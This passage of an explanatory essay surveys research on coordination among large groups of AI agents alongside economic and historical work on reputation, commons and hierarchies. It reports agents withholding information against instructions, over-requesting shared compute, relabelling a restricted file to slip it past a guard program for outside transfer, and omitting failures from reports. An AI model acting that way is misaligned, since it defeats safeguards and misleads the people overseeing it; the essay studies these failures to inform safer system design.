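However, when a question has a right answer, agreement is weak evidence that the group has found it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested groups of 50 Gemma agents on pairs of political positions. For one pair, groups that started evenly split always moved to the same side, but when 90% of the agents started on the other side, almost every run stayed there despite the model's leaning. For *renewable energy* against *fossil fuels*, the group settled on renewables from any starting point. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) scaled its simulations to 10,000 agents, and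 populations of four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims.

The size of the group can also change which option it settles on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can strengthen a model's bias, override it or create a new one, and that the effect doesn't grow linearly with group size. Above a critical population size, the outcomes become predictable from equations. A trial with ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to what a thousand will choose.

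Rising agreement among agents can be a bad sign. *CollabSim* (2026) measured how closely agents' understanding of a shared task matched. In a trading task called Shape Factory, it matched less closely in larger groups because each agent had more partners and trades to track, although GPT-5.5 remained stable. In an investment task called DayTrader, it matched more closely in larger groups. Based on the logs, the agents appeared to have converged on keeping their money to themselves, for fear that others would exploit them.

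Most of these voting experiments also let every agent see the whole group. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents saw only their neighbours in a network and had conflicting interests in the result. They still followed the local majority, which sometimes left the network stuck with blocks of agents on different colours. Allowing private messages cut the number of games that reached full consensus from 28 of 30 to 13.

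### Agreeing by talking

Agreement gets harder when agents have to negotiate it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and told the group to settle on one of those numbers. In every round, the agents proposed a number with a short justification, read the others' proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent had a stake in which number the group chose.

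Of 600 runs without saboteurs, 41.6% ended in a valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16, and most failed groups ran out of time. The models were small, and the larger one did much better. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Merely mentioning that saboteurs might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

These groups were far smaller than the ones that agreed on a letter, only partly because the models were weak. Sixteen agents can start with sixteen different numbers, so there may be no majority to follow. They all move at once, so two camps can each switch to the other's number and still disagree. They also have to recognise when they have agreed.

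Computer scientists worked out decades ago how ordinary programs can reach agreement even when some of them are saboteurs. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that included saboteurs, and found that prompted agents can fail to agree even where classical theory guarantees that an algorithm can succeed. Adding a classical filter restored agreement when every agent could hear every other. The filter is a small institution, in that it sets a fixed procedure for how each agent uses the values it receives.

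### When agents must do different things

Copying the majority doesn't help in a task that requires agents to act differently from one another. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used one such task, a game in which each agent proposes a whole number and the sum has to match a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't talk, see one another's guesses or find out how many agents are in the group.

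Identical agents do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. If ten of them always guess the same number, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can't hit nine out of ten targets. If each responds to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and overshoots, so they all lower their guesses. Some agents have to keep their guess while others adjust, and nobody can tell them which ones should do so.

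Riedl ran the game 7,150 times with GPT-4.1, in groups of 3 to 15. Each extra member cut the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 8%. The effect on the success rate depends on where it starts. For example, if groups of 3 succeeded 80% of the time, groups of 15 would succeed about 60% of the time. The decline was probably not that smooth, because groups of 10 seemed to have the most trouble.

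Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, improved the odds of success, presumably because it made the agents less alike. In groups of 10, Riedl also gave agents different personas and told them to think about what the others might do. These agents settled into more distinct and stable roles, but their success rate didn't change significantly. The ban on talking makes the game harder than most real work, so the 8% figure applies to this game and this model.

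### When agents must combine what they know

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, let agents talk freely but gave each one only part of the data. Their 1,620 experiments covered 30 tasks, groups of 2 to 100 agents, three open models and three ways to communicate: direct messages, broadcasts and shared files. A run succeeds only if every agent submits the right answer. The tasks come in three levels, according to how much information has to move:

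- **Level I, aggregation.** Each agent works on its own data, and someone combines the results. Finding the largest number in the whole dataset is an example.
- **Level II, neighbours.** Each agent depends mainly on the agents next to it, as in a running total that passes down a line.
- **Level III, global shuffle.** Any agent's answer may depend on data held by any other. In a distributed sort, every agent has to produce the complete sorted list.

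DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, had these success rates:

| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 61.7% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 72.0% | 55.3% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 14.3% | 0% |

A designer who needs 60% success could use 20 of these agents on Level I tasks and 2 on Level II tasks, but shouldn't use a group on Level III tasks.

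The total amount of data grew with the group, so the tasks themselves also became harder. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues gave a lone agent all the data and defined the relative coordination cost as

1 − (success rate of *k* agents) / (success rate of one agent with the same data)

On Level III tasks with ten agents' worth of data, a lone GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded 60% of the time and a group of ten succeeded 9% of the time, so the coordination cost was 1 − 9/60, or 85%. At 50 agents, the lone agent succeeded 26.7% of the time and the group never did, so the coordination cost was 100%. Much of the fall in the groups' scores came from the growing data, since the lone agent's success rate also fell, from 80% with the least data to 10% with the most. The ratio can also be misleading because it falls whenever the lone agent's success rate drops faster than the group's. On Level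 I tasks, this lowered the coordination cost from 33% at 10 agents to 24% at 20, although the group did slightly worse.

Message density is the number of messages divided by *N*(*N* − 1), the number of ordered pairs of agents. A density of 1 means that, on average, each agent sent every other agent one message. For DeepSeek-V3.1, density fell from 2.80 with 2 agents to 0.14 with 100. Multiplying density by *N* − 1, the number of possible recipients, gives the average number of messages each agent sent. This was about 11 in a group of 10, 14 in a group of 20, 12 in a group of 50 and 14 in a group of 100, so it seems to have changed little with group size over this range.

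Many of them then answered too early. One agent submitted 208 after contacting 28 of the 100 agents, when the right answer was 114. In another run, 86 of 100 agents agreed on a checksum and the rest gave eleven other answers. Some agents had all the data and still got the sum wrong. The agents often chose sensibly whom to contact. When looking for the largest number, 20 agents sent nearly everything to Agent 0, which became the collector without being appointed. On Level III tasks, collectors like this made results worse because they received more data than they could handle.

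These were open models from 2025, and stronger ones would probably raise all the figures in the table. The group size at which coordination collapses would have to be measured again for those models.

### When agents don't help

Even agents that know whom to ask may not get an answer. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests this with ten agents that hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each task needs four pieces, and a public directory shows who has what. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps a copy, but only the agent that completes the task earns the revenue. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

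A simple program that requests, sends and submits at every opportunity completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, OpenAI's o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. To find out why, the experimenters automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. It reached only 15% when it had to answer requests made by software, because it withheld information. Its private reasoning included remarks about bargaining chips. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both conditions, which suggests that it lacked the ability to do the task.

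Yadav and colleagues also doubled the group to 20 agents. Measured against a ceiling of 400 completed tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.5% to 73.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 66.0% to 50.9%. Six of the eight models declined and two rose slightly. The perfect program still completed 400 tasks, so the larger group could have done as well as the smaller one. Yadav and colleagues report a steeper fall in efficiency for Gemini, from 99.8% to 73.2%, but the first figure is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while the second matches completed tasks divided by 400.

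The fix that worked depended on the problem. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Explicit instructions to request what it needed, send what others asked for, and submit at once doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

### Why a thousand can agree and fifty cannot sort a list

An agent in the voting task needs to know only which side is ahead, but in a distributed sort it needs every other agent's data. Fifty agents need 2,450 messages to send their data directly to one another. If one agent instead collected all the data and sent back the results, 98 messages would be enough, 49 in and 49 out, but that agent would have to sort everything alone. A single GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded at Level III tasks of that size about a quarter of the time.

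Mistakes also last longer in a sort than in a vote. An agent that strays from the majority in a vote will probably return to it the next time it is prompted, because everyone else is still there. Nothing similar restores a number missing from a sorted list, and other agents may copy the faulty list. A sort also has only one right answer, whereas any unanimous vote counts as a success. If each of 50 agents independently gets the answer right 95% of the time, all 50 will be right in only 8% of runs.

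The software also helps the voters by giving each agent a complete, current and truthful list of everyone's opinions before each choice. Without this list, a thousand agents would have to ask one another before every choice, and some might answer late, wrongly or not at all. Anyone who expects a real system to reach agreement at that size should check what would maintain such a list.

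## Making agreements hold among strangers

A thousand agents can agree on a letter partly because none of them gains by dissenting. In trade and shared work, however, agents often gain by breaking an agreement. An AI agent, for example, can take more than its share of a server that others need. A cheat in a small camp soon runs out of partners, but one in a city can move on to people who haven't heard about the cheating. City residents therefore need some other reason to keep their word to people they will never meet again.

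### Free riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described the problem of free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. Suppose some farmers share an irrigation canal. A day's digging costs the digger $10 and adds $30 to the value of the total harvest, which the farmers split equally. If there are two farmers, the digger gets $15 back and so gains even if the other doesn't dig. If there are thirty, the digger gets back only $1. All thirty would gain if everyone dug, since each would spend $10 and receive $30, but each would gain more by leaving the digging to the others.

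Olson concluded that large groups of self-interested people will not serve their common interest unless someone forces them to or offers what he called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on what each person contributed. The argument is weaker when a benefit doesn't have to be divided. For example, an agent that fixes a shared tool for its own use gains as much in a group of a thousand as in a group of ten.

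The farmers will need the canal again next year, so each might agree to dig only as long as the others do. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson tested this idea in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988), using a model in which members cooperate if enough of the others did so last time. They found that reciprocity rarely becomes established in large groups. Strict reciprocators stop as soon as one member slacks, while tolerant ones let slackers benefit from their work. If 90% of a population are strict reciprocators and groups form at random, the chance that everyone else in a reciprocator's group is also one is 90% in a pair, 39% in a group of 10 and 0.6% in a group of 50.

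In Boyd and Richerson's model, members either cooperate fully or not at all. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* let them contribute more or less, as people usually can. Reciprocity then lasted from a much wider range of starting points. But it still spread through a population of slackers only when cooperation was almost as efficient as it could be, so Boyd and Richerson's pessimism about reciprocity in large groups is still largely justified.

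Part of the difficulty is that a farmer who stops digging punishes everyone who uses the canal, while a trader can refuse to deal with one cheat and keep trading with everyone else.

### Trading with random partners

Suppose *N* agents trade in pairs, with new pairs drawn at random each period. An agent that cheats its partner gains *g* once. If the victim then refuses to deal with it, the cheat loses *c* each time they meet again. Let *δ* be the weight an agent gives to the next period relative to this one, or the chance that it will still be trading then.

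The cheat has *N* − 1 possible partners, so it meets this victim again with probability 1/(*N* − 1) in each period. Its expected loss is *c*/(*N* − 1) multiplied by *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ and so on, a series that adds up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Honesty therefore pays when

*g* ≤ *cδ* / ((1 − *δ*)(*N* − 1))

If *g* = *c* and *δ* = 0.99, the right-hand side is 99*c*/(*N* − 1), and cheating brings no net gain in groups of up to 100. In a group of 10,000, the expected loss from cheating is about a hundredth of the gain.

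The limit shrinks quickly when agents are short-lived or gain a lot by cheating. With *g* = *c*, it equals 1/(1 − *δ*). If *δ* is an agent's chance of surviving each period, this is also the number of periods it can expect to trade. Agents that an operator shuts down after about 20 jobs can therefore trade honestly in groups of up to 20. If an agent gains five times as much from cheating as it loses from a lost meeting, the limit at *δ* = 0.99 falls from 100 to 20.

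In theory, if each victim starts cheating everyone, and their victims do the same, the breakdown eventually reaches the original cheat, and fear of this can keep a larger group honest. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed that under such a scheme a minor disturbance can end honest trade altogether. For example, a single agent that cheats by mistake could start the breakdown.

### What a public record adds

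Now suppose that a public record lists every cheat, and that all later partners consult it and refuse to deal with anyone listed. A cheat then loses *c* in every future period, whoever it meets, and honesty pays when

*g* ≤ *cδ* / (1 − *δ*)

The condition no longer depends on *N*. With *δ* = 0.99, the record deters any cheating that gains less than 99*c*, whether there are a hundred agents or a million.

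Someone has to keep the record, so suppose that each agent pays a fee *q* per period to use it. An excluded agent no longer trades but no longer pays the fee either, so exclusion now costs *c* − *q* per period. The condition becomes

*g* ≤ (*c* − *q*)*δ* / (1 − *δ*), or *q* ≤ *c* − *g*(1 − *δ*)/*δ*

With *g* = *c* and *δ* = 0.99, the record still works with a fee of up to 99% of the gains from trade.

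Whether the fee is worth paying depends on what the agents would do without the record. In a group of 100 or fewer, agents do better by being honest even without a record, so the fee is wasted. In a larger group, they might not be able to trade at all without one, and then almost any workable fee is worth paying. They could also split into separate markets of 100, which need no record. If a wider choice of partners raises the gain from each meeting by 20%, the large market is better only when the fee is below 20% of what an agent would earn per meeting in a small one.

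The condition also assumes that agents consult the record. If nobody cheats, checking never turns up a cheater, so each agent would prefer to save the fee and rely on the others to check. If they all do this, cheating becomes profitable again.

### The law merchant

At medieval trade fairs, European merchants often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later. If the goods were bad, the seller might already have left for a city where the fair's judges had no power. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed how judges without police could keep merchants honest.

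Their model assumes that no two traders ever meet twice and that nobody sees how others have behaved. Without an institution, everyone cheats. The model then adds a judge, called the law merchant after the body of commercial custom that such judges applied. Each trade goes through six steps:

1. Each trader can pay a fee *q* to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
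3. A cheated trader who paid the fee can appeal, at a cost *C*.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards damages *J*.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs *f*(*J*), which may be more than *J* because money and goods lose value on the way to the victim.
6. The judge records any judgment left unpaid.

If an honest trade is worth 1 to each side and cheating gains an extra *g*, the system works when

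(1 − *q*)*δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[*g*, *f*(*C*)]

The damages must be large enough to wipe out the gain from cheating and to cover the victim's cost of appealing. But they can't exceed the value of the cheat's future trade, or the cheat will leave without paying. Suitable damages exist only if future trade is worth at least *g* and at least *f*(*C*). The first of these conditions is the one from the matching example with *c* = 1.

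Milgrom and colleagues give traders a reason to check a partner's record by allowing only those who paid the fee for checking to appeal to the judge. If a trader hasn't paid, the partner knows it and has no reason to be honest. Traders therefore pay to protect themselves, and their enquiries also reveal anyone with an unpaid judgment. They lose nothing by refusing to deal with such a debtor, who is already shut out of future trade and so would cheat them.

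One of their numerical examples shows how high the costs can be while the system still works. Cheating earns 7 instead of 1, the fee takes a third of the profit from an honest trade, an appeal costs 3, and half of any damages are lost before they reach the victim. A cheat pays 6 in damages and the victim receives 3, just enough to cover the appeal. With *δ* = 0.9, future trade is worth ⅔ × 9 = 6 after fees, so the cheat is just willing to pay. In the model's equilibrium nobody cheats, so the fee is the only cost traders bear.

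The model draws on the Champagne fairs, the centre of international trade in Europe in the late 12th and early 13th centuries. Merchants there didn't have to ask about each partner, because the organisers admitted only those in good standing. The fairs' size also helped keep merchants honest, whereas a merchant could cheat once at a smaller fair and go back to Champagne, where nobody had excluded him.

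Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, concluded that public institutions rather than private judges enforced contracts at the fairs. That undermines the fairs as an example of trade without public courts, but the conditions in the model don't depend on who appoints the judge. Milgrom and colleagues allowed for a local lord who appoints judges and taxes transactions. They also argued that states later took over enforcement because their power to seize property saved traders the cost of checking every partner.

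### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case of enforcement by reputation involves the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could easily report a low price and keep some of the money. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) defends his long-standing argument that an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing the business of all the others. Genoese merchants a century later relied more on courts and on each merchant's own threat to stop dealing with an agent who cheated him.

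Much of the evidence comes from letters kept in a synagogue in old Cairo. In one, a trader in Jerusalem called Abūn ben Sadaqa complains that no one has been repudiated as much as he has. Others had accused him of embezzling the money of a "Maghribi elder". In another, he says nobody in the region will go into business with him.

Edwards and Ogilvie also dispute this case. They say that Abūn's accusers went to a court of law, and that the Maghribis combined reputation with legal enforcement much as European merchants did. Greif replies that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered. He agrees that the Maghribis used courts, for example to register agreements and make misconduct public, but says they enforced agreements mainly through reputation. By his count, his critics' sources mention only four legal disputes between merchants and agents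 in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim ones.

That count isn't decisive, because people didn't deposit papers in the synagogue systematically and other cases may have left no trace there. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the surviving papers can't show how often merchants took legal action. The letters do show that people with no direct stake punished Abūn, but they are better evidence that reputation worked than that it could have worked without courts.

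Reputation can work among traders who aren't a close-knit group. In a small-world network, most links are local, but a few connect distant clusters, so any two members are only a few steps apart. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, uses the Maghribi traders to argue that such networks can support trade among large numbers of people who live far apart.

### Sharing a commons

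Among fishers, or farmers who share a water supply, anyone who takes too much leaves less for everyone. There is no single victim to punish the offender, and the others may not know who did it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such shared resources for much of her career. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner questioned the common assumption that people can't keep promises they are tempted to break unless an outsider enforces them.

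Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, summarises the laboratory work. In each period, eight people received 10 or 25 tokens each, which they could invest in a shared resource or in an activity with a fixed return. The group earned the most if its members invested a total of 36 tokens in the shared resource. Self-interested players would invest 8 each, or 64 in total, and earn 39% of the best possible return. The table shows what groups with 25 tokens per person actually earned, as a percentage of the best possible return.

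| Conditions | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One conversation | 55% | 55% |
| A conversation before every decision | 73% | 73% |
| Fines, no talking | 37% | 9% |
| Fines and one conversation | 85% | 67% |
| Conversation, then a vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

A player had to pay a fee to fine someone else. When players could not talk, they fined one another so often that the group did worse than with no fines. They mostly fined people who had overinvested, but some fines seem to have been revenge against players suspected of imposing earlier fines. In groups that talked and then voted for fines, only 4% of decisions broke the agreement, compared with 25% in groups that talked only once and had no fines.

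The last row probably overstates what voting adds, since groups that chose to have fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. The evidence that talking helps is stronger. Groups with only 10 tokens per person rose from 34% to 99% when they could talk repeatedly. Talking did more than help players work out the best joint strategy, because when another experimenter told players that strategy, they changed their behaviour for only one round. It also let players make promises and tell off anyone who broke one, although they didn't know who that was.

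Eight people in a room are a long way from a city. For larger and longer-lasting groups, Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had run for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight design principles that the lasting ones shared:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users contribute is in proportion to what they get.
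3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to organise themselves.
8. In large systems, small groups run their own affairs within larger ones.

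Valencia's irrigators, one of Ostrom's cases, have a water court that meets weekly outside the cathedral and rules on disputes on the spot. Ostrom's principles come from comparing cases, so they don't show what would happen if a designer added one of them to a failing system. They do explain why fines worked so badly among players who couldn't talk. Those players had monitoring and penalties, but no say in the rules and no way to settle a dispute except with another fine.

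The eighth principle is the main one that lets groups grow. It resembles the nested families of the !Kung camps, except that Ostrom's larger groups also have rules and officers. A thousand irrigators don't have to watch one another if each small canal has its own monitor and the groups using the canals only have to agree on how much water each group may take.

### Fairness and punishment in fifteen societies

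People also bring habits of fairness to a deal, and these differ between societies. For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran three experiments with money in 15 populations, including foragers, herders and farmers. In one, a player divided a sum with an anonymous partner who had to accept any offer. In another, a third person watched the division and could give up some of their own money to take a larger amount from a stingy player.

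People who bought a larger share of their food in markets made fairer offers, and people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair ones. Henrich and colleagues interpret this as evidence that societies needed norms of fairness towards strangers to grow, and that these norms developed along with markets. The market result is a correlation, so it could also mean that fair-minded people find it easier to trade.

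The result for community size fits the matching example well. Where everyone knows everyone, gossip and the loss of a few partners may be enough to deter cheating. In a larger community, someone with no stake in a dispute has to be willing to punish cheats, and many people in these societies were.

### AI agents with a shared resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five AI agents fish from a shared lake. Most models overfished and depleted the stock, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was critical to the successes, as it was for the players in Ostrom's experiments.

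Reputation helps only some models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had agents repeatedly decide how much to give to a partner, who received more than the giver lost. Each agent could see how its partner had recently behaved. Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative over the generations than those running Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, only the Claude agents used this to do even better.

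In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let AI agents choose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. In an earlier, similar game, most people avoided the group with sanctions at first but joined it once they saw its members earn more. The AI agents were less consistent. Some models kept cooperating at a high level, others cooperated on and off or gradually stopped, and some stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, cooperated poorly. Similarly, o3, a later reasoning model, withheld information from other agents even though sharing it carried no penalty.

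These models are now old, and the same sanction helped one model and did nothing for another. The experiments are therefore more useful for showing what to test than for predicting how newer models will behave.

In an August 2026 experiment on written limits instead of punishment, Abdullah X (*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*) had four agents share 100 units of computing power for one round. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and submitted one request. If the requests totaled more than 100, everyone got a proportional share. In some runs the software capped every request at 30 units, and X varied whether the agents knew the number.

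Revealing the limit made some agents ask for more than they needed. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were instructed to maximise everyone's welfare, 2 of 256 requested exactly 30 when the limit was hidden, and 16 did so when they could see it. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced that number to zero. This does not show that AI agents follow a written rule better than people do, because the game lasted only one round, and people who were told the best joint strategy also followed it for one round.

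Telling agents to serve the group didn't guarantee a good result either. With no limit, GPT-4.1 Mini agents achieved 99.7% of the possible value when each looked after its own task, but only 82.5% when told to maximise the total. Some requested far more than their own task required, apparently because they had taken responsibility for the whole system's needs. With the hidden limit, efficiency rose to 95.8%. X found this pattern in only one model and after the main analysis, so it needs a separate test. The pattern illustrates the warning in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, that well-behaved agents sharing a finite resource can still produce a bad result together.

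### False records, idle punishers and new names

All of these systems depend on accurate records. Suppose the record wrongly lists an honest agent as a cheat in 1% of periods, and exclusion is permanent. An honest agent then has a 0.99 probability of staying in good standing each period, so the future is worth less to it. In the matching example, the effective *δ* falls from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and the largest temptation the record can deter falls from 99*c* to about 49*c*. If the record catches only half of all cheating, the limit is also halved.

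Abūn eventually refuted the charge against him but had little success in rebuilding his business network. Shorter punishments limit the harm from mistaken accusations. Milgrom and colleagues show that a single round of punishment can be enough if everyone knows who cheated in the last round. If an honest trade is worth 1, cheating gains an extra 1, and a cheated trader loses 1, then an offender who lets the next partner cheat them in return ends up 2 worse off in that round. This deters cheating when *δ* is above one half. Ostrom's fifth principle also favours light penalties for a first offence.

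The keeper of the record may be dishonest. A judge could threaten to list an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader pays a bribe. In Milgrom and colleagues' extended model, traders refuse, because they expect that anyone who pays once will have to pay again and again. The judge then gains nothing by making the threat. Refusing means missing a trade, though, so this works only if

*g* ≤ (1 − *q*)(2*δ* − 1) / (1 − *δ*)

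The example above, in which cheating gained an extra 6, fails this test because the right-hand side is only 5.3. A system that barely works with an honest judge may therefore fail with a corrupt one. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be even harder to stop traders with real debts from paying the judge to hide them.

AI agents can also defeat a safeguard if the software relies on a part of the record that they can change. In another of X's experiments, an agent had a restricted file and could earn more by sending it to an outside organisation. One guard program checked the file's current label, which the agent could alter by reformatting or relabelling the file. In 96 runs designed to test this weakness, agents got the file past the guard 22 times. Another guard checked the file's original restriction and any approvals granted since, and it stopped every attempt. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted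 for 18 of the 22 breaches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini had none.

An accurate record is no use if nobody acts on it. People may not act, because a boycott can cost the punisher a profitable trade and monitoring takes time. In Franz Weissing and Ostrom's model of irrigation, water theft stays in check only if monitors gain enough from catching thieves to make up for the effort of looking for them. Similarly, the law merchant's fee works because it gives each trader something in return for checking. An operator of AI agents can instead have the software block anyone on the list, so no agent has to choose to punish. But if agents have the choice, a designer should test whether they use it. Punishment can also enforce bad agreements, such as price-fixing among sellers.

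New names are a bigger problem for AI agents than for merchants. If an excluded agent can return at once under another name, it loses nothing by being excluded and always gains by cheating. One remedy is to make newcomers wait before trading. With *δ* = 0.99 and *g* = *c*, an agent loses slightly less from one period without trade than it gains by cheating, so the wait has to last two periods, or eleven if cheating gains ten times as much. Honest newcomers have to wait as well. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are easy to replace.

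A waiting period works badly against an operator who can start a thousand copies. The operator can put spare identities through it while other copies trade, and so loses almost nothing when one is caught. A refundable deposit larger than *g* is harder to avoid, because every identity ties up money and a cheat forfeits it. Holding operators responsible for their agents, as Törnberg proposes, would also help, but it requires an identity system that operators can't easily evade.

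## Dividing a goal through a hierarchy

Records and penalties can keep ten thousand agents from cheating one another, but a group with one large goal, whose parts have to fit together, also needs a way to divide the work. In a hierarchy, the agent at the top splits the goal into a few parts and assigns each to a subordinate. Subordinates whose parts are still too big split them again, until every piece is small enough for one worker. Each superior then checks that its subordinates' results fit together and passes a single result up.

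No agent has to hold the whole goal in detail. The top agent needs a short description of each part and of how the parts connect, while a worker needs only its own part. This suits AI agents, whose context windows are limited.

### Levels and links

Suppose that 10,000 workers need supervision and that each superior can handle ten subordinates. The workers need 1,000 superiors, who need 100 superiors of their own, who need 10, who report to one agent at the top. There are four levels of links between the top agent and a worker. Every agent except the top one has a single link to its superior, so the number of links is

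10,000 + 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 11,110

If the 10,000 workers all dealt with one another directly, they would have 49,995,000 links, 4,500 times as many as in the hierarchy. At one minute per link per day, each worker would need nearly seven days' worth of time every day, while the busiest agents in the hierarchy, with ten subordinates and one superior, need 11 minutes.

The number of levels in a hierarchy grows slowly with the number of workers. With *N* workers and *s* subordinates per superior, there are log *N* / log *s* levels, so a million workers need six levels if each superior has ten subordinates.

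The hierarchy also has drawbacks. The group has to support 1,111 superiors who do none of the direct work. Two workers in different branches may be eight links apart, four up and four down. If one of the ten agents just below the top fails, 1,000 workers lose contact with the rest until someone replaces it.

### What gets lost on the way down

Instructions can also change as they pass from level to level. The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If every link preserves the same fraction *α*, and nothing lost at one link reappears at the next, the share that survives *k* links is

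*A* = *α*^*k*

| Preserved at each link | 2 links (100 workers) | 4 links (10,000 workers) | 6 links (1 million workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% |

Williamson's evidence came from experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass on a story or picture in a chain. In one case, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat. Bartlett noted that people in such chains often believed they had left out nothing important.

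A designer can shorten the chain by giving each superior more subordinates. Raising the number from 10 to 100 reduces the levels of links needed for 10,000 workers from four to two, but leaves each superior a tenth of the time for each subordinate. If each link in the taller hierarchy preserves 95% of the goal, the flatter one is better only if each of its links preserves more than 90%.

Williamson used control loss to explain why firms stop growing. Suppose that every agent costs $1, that a worker who perfectly follows the top agent's intentions produces $2, and that each superior has ten subordinates. If each link preserves 80% of those intentions, the most profitable hierarchy has 100 workers and two levels of links. Its 111 agents cost $111 and produce $128, and a third level would make it unprofitable. If each link preserves 90%, which halves the control loss per link, the most profitable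 hierarchy has 100,000 workers, a thousand times as many.

The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disputed that losses must accumulate, arguing that effective monitoring could let a firm grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reply that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. This holds when each agent hears only from the one above, but a superior who compares finished work with the original instruction can catch mistakes made at any level in between.

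Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated an honest superior and an obedient subordinate whose messages always get slightly garbled. Bad information led to worse requests, which brought back worse information. Control varied but never collapsed when the quality of answers was proportional to the quality of requests. After they changed the model so that poor requests produced disproportionately poor answers, control collapsed within 100 rounds in eight of ten runs.

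### Losses between AI agents

Software can copy an instruction exactly, so AI agents needn't lose information as Bartlett's volunteers did. But a superior usually writes a new brief for each subtask, which introduces mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Williamson's formula to chains of AI agents. If each link loses 3% of the intent it receives, about 14% of the user's intent is lost over five links and 26% over ten. The 3% is illustrative, and one measured loss was larger.

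*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on looking up facts such as the publication years of several books. An agent either searched the web itself or had to delegate each search to a copy of itself and saw only the copy's final answer. For facts old enough to be in the models' training data, both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy. For newer facts, accuracy was 75% without delegation and 66% with it, so delegation preserved about 88% of the single agent's accuracy. If losses multiplied at each level, four levels of delegation would preserve about 60% of it.

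Some of the errors came from superiors adding false details to their briefs. One superior asked for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a book. Other errors came from subordinates leaving information out of their reports. One subordinate didn't mention that it couldn't open a web page, so its superior kept sending the same request. Telling subordinates to report such failures helped only a little.

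A brief with too little information also causes problems. According to *SearchSwarm* (2026), subordinates given only a simple instruction tend to search aimlessly or check facts their superior has already confirmed. In its system, each brief must therefore explain why the subtask matters, what the group already knows, what remains uncertain, and which approaches have failed.

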